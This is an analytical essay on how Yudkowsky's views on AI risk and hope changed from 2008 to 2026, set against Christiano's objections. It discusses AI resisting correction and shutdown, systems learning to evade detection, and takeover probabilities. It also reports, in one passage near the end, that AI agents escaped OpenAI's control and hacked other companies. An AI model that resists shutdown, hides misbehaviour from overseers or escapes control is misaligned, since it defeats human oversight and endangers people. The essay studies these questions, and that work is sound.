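Even if developers could set an AI's goals, they would still have to choose them. In point 24, Yudkowsky describes two approaches and judges both unworkable. The first is to build a "Sovereign" that wants exactly what humanity would want on reflection, so it would be safe even if nobody could stop it. He thinks human values are far too complicated to teach on the first try.

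The other is to build a corrigible AI, which doesn't fully share our values but lets people correct it and shut it down. Yudkowsky thinks this conflicts with pursuing almost any goal competently, because "you can't bring the coffee if you're dead". He compares training an AI to be corrigible to training a system until it understands addition and then teaching it that 222 + 222 is 555. The exception might hold on familiar problems, but it would probably break on new ones. MIRI had tried and failed to find a coherent formula for an agent that would let people shut it down without trying to make them do so.

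Christiano regards that failure as weak evidence, because society had put very little effort into the problem and he thinks MIRI would also fail on most problems that established fields solve routinely. He is probably right about the formula, but the coffee argument depends instead on whether trained systems really come to reason about goals in this way. Christiano thinks Yudkowsky's arguments about that are too sloppy to justify his confidence in them.

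The objection to a Sovereign is hard to reconcile with Yudkowsky's low bar, since people might survive an AI whose values were only roughly right. evhub wrote that he would probably pick what Claude 3 Opus would want on reflection over what a median human would want, but called it "a pretty close call". If so, language models may have absorbed more of human values than Yudkowsky thought possible on a first try. But this is one researcher's impression, and Yudkowsky repeats in his 2026 essay that an AI can understand what people value without wanting it.

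### A field without a plan

Finally, in points 38 to 43, Yudkowsky argues that nobody is on course to overcome these difficulties. He writes that most people in AI safety choose problems on which they can appear to succeed. Because the field can't recognise real progress, he thinks an extra billion dollars would mostly produce noise. He says a world that was going to survive would have a written plan by now, and the people responsible for it would be looking for its flaws. He thinks every candidate plan in our world has gaping holes, and that he is still the only person who could have written the list.

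Christiano agrees that many projects avoid the key difficulties and that no existing plan was likely to work without a lot of revision. But he doesn't think worlds where humanity survives have the kind of plan Yudkowsky is looking for. He also denies that the list shows anything about other researchers' abilities, and points to a report by the Alignment Research Center, which he heads. By his count, the report describes at least ten difficulties as serious as those in the list, and about half of them are missing from the list.

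A commenter under Christiano's reply had privately written down their own disagreements with the list and found that many matched Christiano's. Yudkowsky asked, "Why privately?!" The notes count against Yudkowsky's claim to be the only one who could do this work, but because they were private, they did nothing to correct that impression.

Christiano had not become much more hopeful about the available methods by November 2026. In another of Patel's interviews, *Paul Christiano* (2026), he judged that no single current approach had better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence, though several together might do better. He hopes that AIs will find the solution themselves while they are rapidly improving AI. This is a loose plan, but nobody could have written it down and checked it for flaws in 2022.

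### How much weight his confidence deserves

Ben Garfinkel's *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022) examines Yudkowsky's earlier forecasts and leaves most of these technical questions aside. In 1999 Yudkowsky guessed that transformative nanotechnology would arrive by 2010 and, on Garfinkel's reading, expected it to cause human extinction by default. In 2001 he apparently expected his own small team to build a superhuman AI between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010. In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, he imagined a team in a basement discovering a few deep insights and building an AI that could reprogram itself, but progress since then has required huge amounts of computing power and data.

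Garfinkel said that he had cherry-picked these examples, and he later conceded that he had not properly supported his conclusion about how far people should defer to Yudkowsky. A MIRI employee replied that Yudkowsky wrote most of the nanotechnology essay at 17 and that the 2001 forecast came with a warning that it was only a guess, but agreed that he had underestimated how much computing power AGI was likely to need. Another critic argued that anyone who makes large claims in a new field will have a mixed record, and that readers should correct for Yudkowsky's overconfidence but still take the general direction of his views seriously.

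That seems a fair way to use the record. Some of the failed forecasts were too gloomy, but the one about his own team was far too hopeful, so together they are better evidence of overconfidence than of habitual pessimism. The basement forecast matters most for the list, because researchers can learn more from a long series of increasingly capable models than from a sudden breakthrough. So far AI has developed more as Christiano expected.

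That may not last. Christiano told Patel there was about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers didn't slow down. He put the risk of an AI takeover in that year closer to 10% than 1%, and significantly above 10% if developers went at full speed without precautions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, summarises Christiano's message as a 50% chance of disaster if they go as fast as they can.

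Yudkowsky and his colleagues remain more pessimistic. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), which Yudkowsky co-wrote, predicts human extinction if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current methods. Christiano still considers that much less likely than they do, but a year would leave little time for the gradual learning that many of his 2022 objections relied on.

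## Did Yudkowsky reverse himself? His statements and actions from 2008 to 2026

Yudkowsky does not appear to have published a comparison of the 2008 essay with the 2022 posts, but he has described how his own effort changed. In the April 2022 post he wrote that he "fought hardest" when humanity's chance of survival seemed to be around 50%, though he doesn't say which years those were. He burned himself out "to some degree", knowing at the time that he couldn't keep going like that forever, and did not regret it. By April 2022 he was taking some time off and trying "a little less hard".

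He explained this with the logistic success curve. Effort changes the chance of survival most where the curve is steep, so he spent his effort there. Someone whose real aim was to collect dignity would have had no reason to favor the steep part, because one bit of log odds earns the same dignity anywhere on the curve. Yudkowsky offered dignity as a reason to keep working once effort could change the chance of survival only very slightly.

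### Before the April post

His pessimism had been building in public for more than a year. In 2017 MIRI had begun a new, engineering-heavy programme of alignment research. In December 2020 Nate Soares wrote, in a passage quoted in MIRI's 2024 strategy update, that the programme had "largely failed", because neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. Soares added that they were looking for other plans that might "have a shot at working".

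In November 2021 someone asked Yudkowsky how he would redirect alignment researchers if he could give them orders. He first answered "I don't know", and said he saw no way out "through hard work alone". In 2016, by contrast, he had told the science writer John Horgan in *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins* that outcomes would not be good by default, but that people could make them good through hard work, which the key actors might have no immediate incentive to do.

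The 2021 answer also contains the main idea and the key phrase of the April post, so neither began as an April Fool's joke. Yudkowsky wrote that hard work would not be enough and that people should prepare for an unknown miracle, which he thought probably looked like "trying to die with more dignity on the mainline". In other discussions that winter, he used "dignity" to rate how competently an AI company would behave. If its staff noticed that a system had learned to avoid whatever they would detect as bad, and backed off in alarm, humanity would die with "unrealistic amounts of dignity". He expected the staff to be pleased instead.

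### The case that he reversed himself

The argument for a reversal has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The 2008 essay demands that people intend to win, and warns that expecting to fail lowers their standards.
2. The 2022 post calls survival unattainable and tells readers not to set their hearts on it.
3. So the 2022 post recommends the state of mind that the 2008 essay warned against.

The first premise is true but narrower than it sounds. Even in 2008, Yudkowsky thought most people should stick to what is possible, so he was not giving general advice. He also never told anyone to expect success.

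The second premise describes the post accurately, and it brings the two texts close to contradiction. Yudkowsky tells readers not to put all their emotion into "a reward you probably won't get", and to concentrate on dignity because they can obtain it. He says that anyone who earns humanity one more point of dignity dies with a hundred points of their own. In *Trying to Try* he had objected to the same kind of swap, replacing a goal you may miss with one you are sure to reach. The April post also gives credit for trying. He writes that he would not have wanted Earth to die without anyone having tried, whereas in 2008 he had allowed only winning and failing.

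The conclusion follows only if caring less about winning has the same effect as expecting to lose. Yudkowsky guards against that effect by defining dignity so that a person who stops early earns less of it, but people can still decide too soon that they have done enough. His earlier account of human psychology implies that many readers of the April post would be in danger of lowering their standards. He doesn't recommend this, but the post makes it easier for them to do so without noticing.

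### The case that he did not

People who think Yudkowsky did not reverse himself can point to several rules that appear in both texts. In 2008 he would not let people raise an honest estimate by "one iota", and in 2022 he tells them to decide which world they live in "by figuring out what is true". In 2008 he took the ease of a proposal as a sign that its author had missed the problem, and in 2022 he criticizes clever schemes even more harshly. In both texts he accepts that the effort may fail. He also still uses "impossible" in its 2008 sense when he writes that people in the worlds that survive "tried to shape up their impossible chances" until something unexpected helped them.

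Most of these rules concern what to believe and which plans to reject. Someone who had stopped working altogether could still obey them, so they don't show that Yudkowsky kept the demand to win. He also forecast defeat in 2022, whereas in 2008 he had treated it as a risk that a person accepted on taking up the problem.

The definition of dignity is better evidence. It counts only what makes survival more likely, so someone following the April post should mostly choose the same projects as someone following the 2008 essay. The two differ in what they tell readers to want. The 2008 essay tells them to want victory while seeing every reason it won't come, whereas the April post says that enough dignity might mean "we won't die at all" and then tells them not to count on it.

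### Same rules, worse evidence

A third reading is that Yudkowsky kept his rules and the evidence got worse. This explains quite well why he refused to give odds in 2008 and gave them freely in 2022. He had called any figure "wildly unstable" because it depended on his own choices and on things nobody yet knew. By the end of 2020 he had made many of those choices. His institute had tried its best ideas, and he had no replacement he believed in. With fewer choices left to make, he could give a steadier estimate.

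Yudkowsky still generally disliked giving numbers. In a comment, Martin Randall quotes him calling it "a cognitively harmful sort of activity" to name particular years for AGI's arrival, and worrying that his stated probabilities would be "stupider" than his intuitions. He could be bolder about survival because a chance near zero takes less precision to state. Someone who believes the chance is tiny can say "0%" without deciding between one in a hundred and one in a thousand.

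Such a large fall in the odds is harder to explain. In the 2025 New York Times article *A.I.’s Prophet of Doom Wants to Shut It All Down*, the reporter recalls that when they first met, Yudkowsky put the reporter's risk of being killed by AI at 99.5%. If that leaves humanity a 0.5% chance, the odds of survival are 1 to 199. Moving there from even odds takes evidence 199 times as likely if humanity dies as if it survives, or about 7.6 bits.

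The failure of MIRI's programme can't by itself justify lowering the chance of survival from 50% to 0.5%. Even if the programme was certain to fail in every world where humanity dies, a drop that large would require it to succeed in 198 of every 199 worlds where humanity lives. That is implausible, because somebody else might solve the problem, or AI might turn out to be easier to align than MIRI thought.

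So most of the fall must have had other causes. MIRI wrote in its update that its view was bleak mainly because people's technical understanding of how to align a smarter-than-human system fell vastly short of what the task was likely to require. It also thought most of the field was not working on the core difficulties. These are judgements about research, and Paul Christiano, who saw much the same record, stayed far more hopeful. Even some of MIRI's own researchers were much less sure of doom. The evidence did get worse, but it supports near-certainty of doom only when combined with Yudkowsky's theory of why alignment is hard.

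A commenter under the update made a related objection. They guessed that only ten to twenty people had ever formed an original approach to alignment, and that many of them shared the same basic assumptions. Physicists of the late nineteenth century spent decades looking for the ether, the supposed medium for light, because they all assumed that absolute rest existed. Progress may have looked impossible to them when the real problem was a wrong concept. The commenter thought MIRI might be in the same position and worried that "generalized hopelessness" would discourage people from trying. Yudkowsky made a similar argument in 2008, when he said that confused people find no solutions whether or not any exist.

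The third reading also leaves out new advice in the April post, which tells people who have settled on a very low estimate what to aim for. Yudkowsky could have added this advice while keeping all his old rules, and people who see a reversal are reacting to the addition.

### From technical research to law

Yudkowsky's actions after 2022 better show whether he gave up. He largely abandoned one strategy for survival and took up another that he had once dismissed.

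In 2016, Horgan asked Yudkowsky what he would do as King of the World. After listing many economic reforms, Yudkowsky said that the obvious response to AI would be a secret research project on an island, with pay matching the top hedge funds, so that people could study AGI without publishing work that brought the end of the world closer. Even as king, he didn't see how any law he could reasonably decree would delay AI for very long "on a planet where computers are already ubiquitous", unless he had magical powers or "an utterly unshakeable regime".

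In the April 2022 post, he wrote that the problem wasn't primarily social or political. He thought that if DeepMind and Anthropic both held back, Facebook's AI laboratory would destroy the world perhaps a year later. This argues against relying on restraint by a few companies, but it doesn't apply to a ban that binds everyone. He made that exception explicit in point 4 of "A List of Lethalities" that June, writing that restraint by all the most powerful developers would only postpone the deadline unless progress in both computer hardware and software stopped completely worldwide. He had already identified the halt he would later recommend, but he presented it as a condition nobody was going to meet.

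In a March 2023 article in TIME magazine, Yudkowsky called for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs. Governments would enforce it through an international agreement, and if a country defied it, they would have to be willing to destroy the datacentre involved by airstrike.

MIRI made the same turn during 2023 and explained it in the update. Until then it had put much more hope in a technical solution, because the obstacles to such a treaty were so obvious. But it became even less hopeful that a technical solution would come in time, partly because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 impressed some of its staff more than they had expected. The public and policymakers also took the danger more seriously than MIRI had predicted. When its chief executive attended a US Senate forum, the majority leader opened by asking everyone for their probability of doom. MIRI decided to put policy and communication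 ahead of research. If governments wouldn't agree to a moratorium, it wanted them at least to build an "off switch", the legal and technical means to impose one later.

One researcher there, Lisa Thiergart, disagreed. She argued in a footnote that research was MIRI's greater advantage in the longer run and that technical work aimed at regulators and company decision makers would achieve more than public argument. Yudkowsky and Soares had moved furthest from the old programme. According to another footnote, they believed that humanity should not attempt technical alignment at all at its current level of intelligence. It should first make people smarter, for instance by uploading human minds to computers, and leave the problem to those smarter people.

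Yudkowsky reversed what he had told people to work on. In 2008 his example of an impossible problem worth attacking was Friendly AI, and by 2023 he thought nobody then living should attempt it. But "Shut Up and Do the Impossible!" had not tied the intention to succeed to any one method, so someone who found one method closed could keep that intention and look for another.

The turn also fits the April post's advice to stay ready for a miracle. The public's reaction in 2023 was a small miracle in Yudkowsky's sense. MIRI called the reaction "a glimmer of hope", and described its own policy work as very unlikely to save humanity, but more likely to do so than any other plan it knew of.

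It fits less well with another rule in the same post, which says that a plan in an untested domain that seems to have a 40% chance of working has no chance. MIRI itself thought the treaty's chances were worse than 40%. Yudkowsky might answer that diplomacy is less treacherous than building an alien mind, and he has a precedent to cite. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026), he recalls that some people in the 1940s and 1950s thought only a world dictatorship could stop every country from getting nuclear weapons. Countries slowed the spread for decades without one. The parallel is helpful but limited, because governments already knew what a nuclear explosion did, and many still doubt that superintelligence would kill anyone.

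### What he has said about hope since 2023

In the same April 2026 essay, Yudkowsky proposes collecting the specialised chips that developers use for large AIs in a limited number of datacentres under international supervision. He had told Horgan that computers were everywhere, but here he treats the most important ones as expensive and scarce enough to control. He also reports being surprised by politicians. People proposing a national ban on new datacentres had asked for his opinion, and he told them that a superintelligence could kill just as easily from another country. They later added limits on exporting the chips. He thought his words might have had some effect and wrote that he was "amazed, awed, and a little humbled".

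The essay also explains why Yudkowsky thinks no extreme and unethical act would save the world, which the April 2022 post asserted with little explanation. Somebody had thrown a petrol bomb at the house of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Yudkowsky argues that such attacks can't work even on his own premises. If one company closed, others would buy its chips, and if one researcher died, somebody else would make the same discovery a few months later. Stopping 5% of AI research would not save 5% of the people, because everyone would still die, only slightly later.

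That last argument doesn't fit well with the idea of dignity, which gives credit for every small improvement in the odds. Neither does a remark he made to The New York Times around the time his book came out. The Decoder's *If anyone builds it everyone dies researchers warn* quotes him as calling anything short of a global shutdown "a sad little consolation prize on the way to death". In 2022 he had praised Chris Olah's transparency work for adding a little dignity. Three years later he had a goal that he thought might work, and small gains impressed him less.

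Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. Reviewers connected the book with Yudkowsky's earlier pessimism, and *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) begins with the April 2022 post. But the book's title is a conditional. The post forecast that humanity would fail, while the book says what will happen if somebody builds a superintelligence, so readers can still try to prevent that. MIRI also began practical work, and its 2025 fundraising appeal mentions an annotated draft of a treaty.

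Yudkowsky's tone became less resigned too. He says in the April 2026 essay that nobody knows a ban would require a worldwide tyranny, or at least not so surely "that we should all lie down and die instead". The essay ends, "So let's not die! Let's save everyone!" For the book's first anniversary, Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien (2026) posted *One Year Closer* (So8res is Soares's username). They recount a bad year, in which AI agents escaped OpenAI's control and hacked other companies, and give away 1,000 electronic copies of the book "in celebration of still being alive and fighting". They add that "we need all hands on deck". Public appeals are weak evidence of private expectations, but it would be odd for people who had given up to spend their time making them.

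Yudkowsky has said much less about how hard he is working. In *Eliezer's Unteachable Methods of Sanity* (December 2025), he describes how he copes while still expecting the world to end. He finds going mad with despair a cliché, he remembers that the end of the world isn't about him, and he decides to stay sane. He doesn't mention his odds. One commenter asked whether he was still trying to bring about a good outcome and, if so, what the plan was, since acting sanely also requires knowing what to do.

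The piece does bear on how anyone can fully intend something without believing it will happen, a question the 2008 essay left open. Yudkowsky says he can occasionally get himself out of bed by picturing himself getting up and letting the image turn into movement. The image feels like a prediction, but he treats it as a plan. He isn't trying to convince himself that he will get up, and he keeps his real estimate of whether he will separate. If he is right about what goes on in his head, a person could firmly intend to do something while honestly expecting to fail.

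Yudkowsky is describing his own introspection, and he expects almost nobody to recognise it. Getting out of bed is also mostly up to him, unlike a treaty between the United States and China. The method might explain how he keeps working against odds he considers terrible, but it can't show whether the work has any chance of succeeding.
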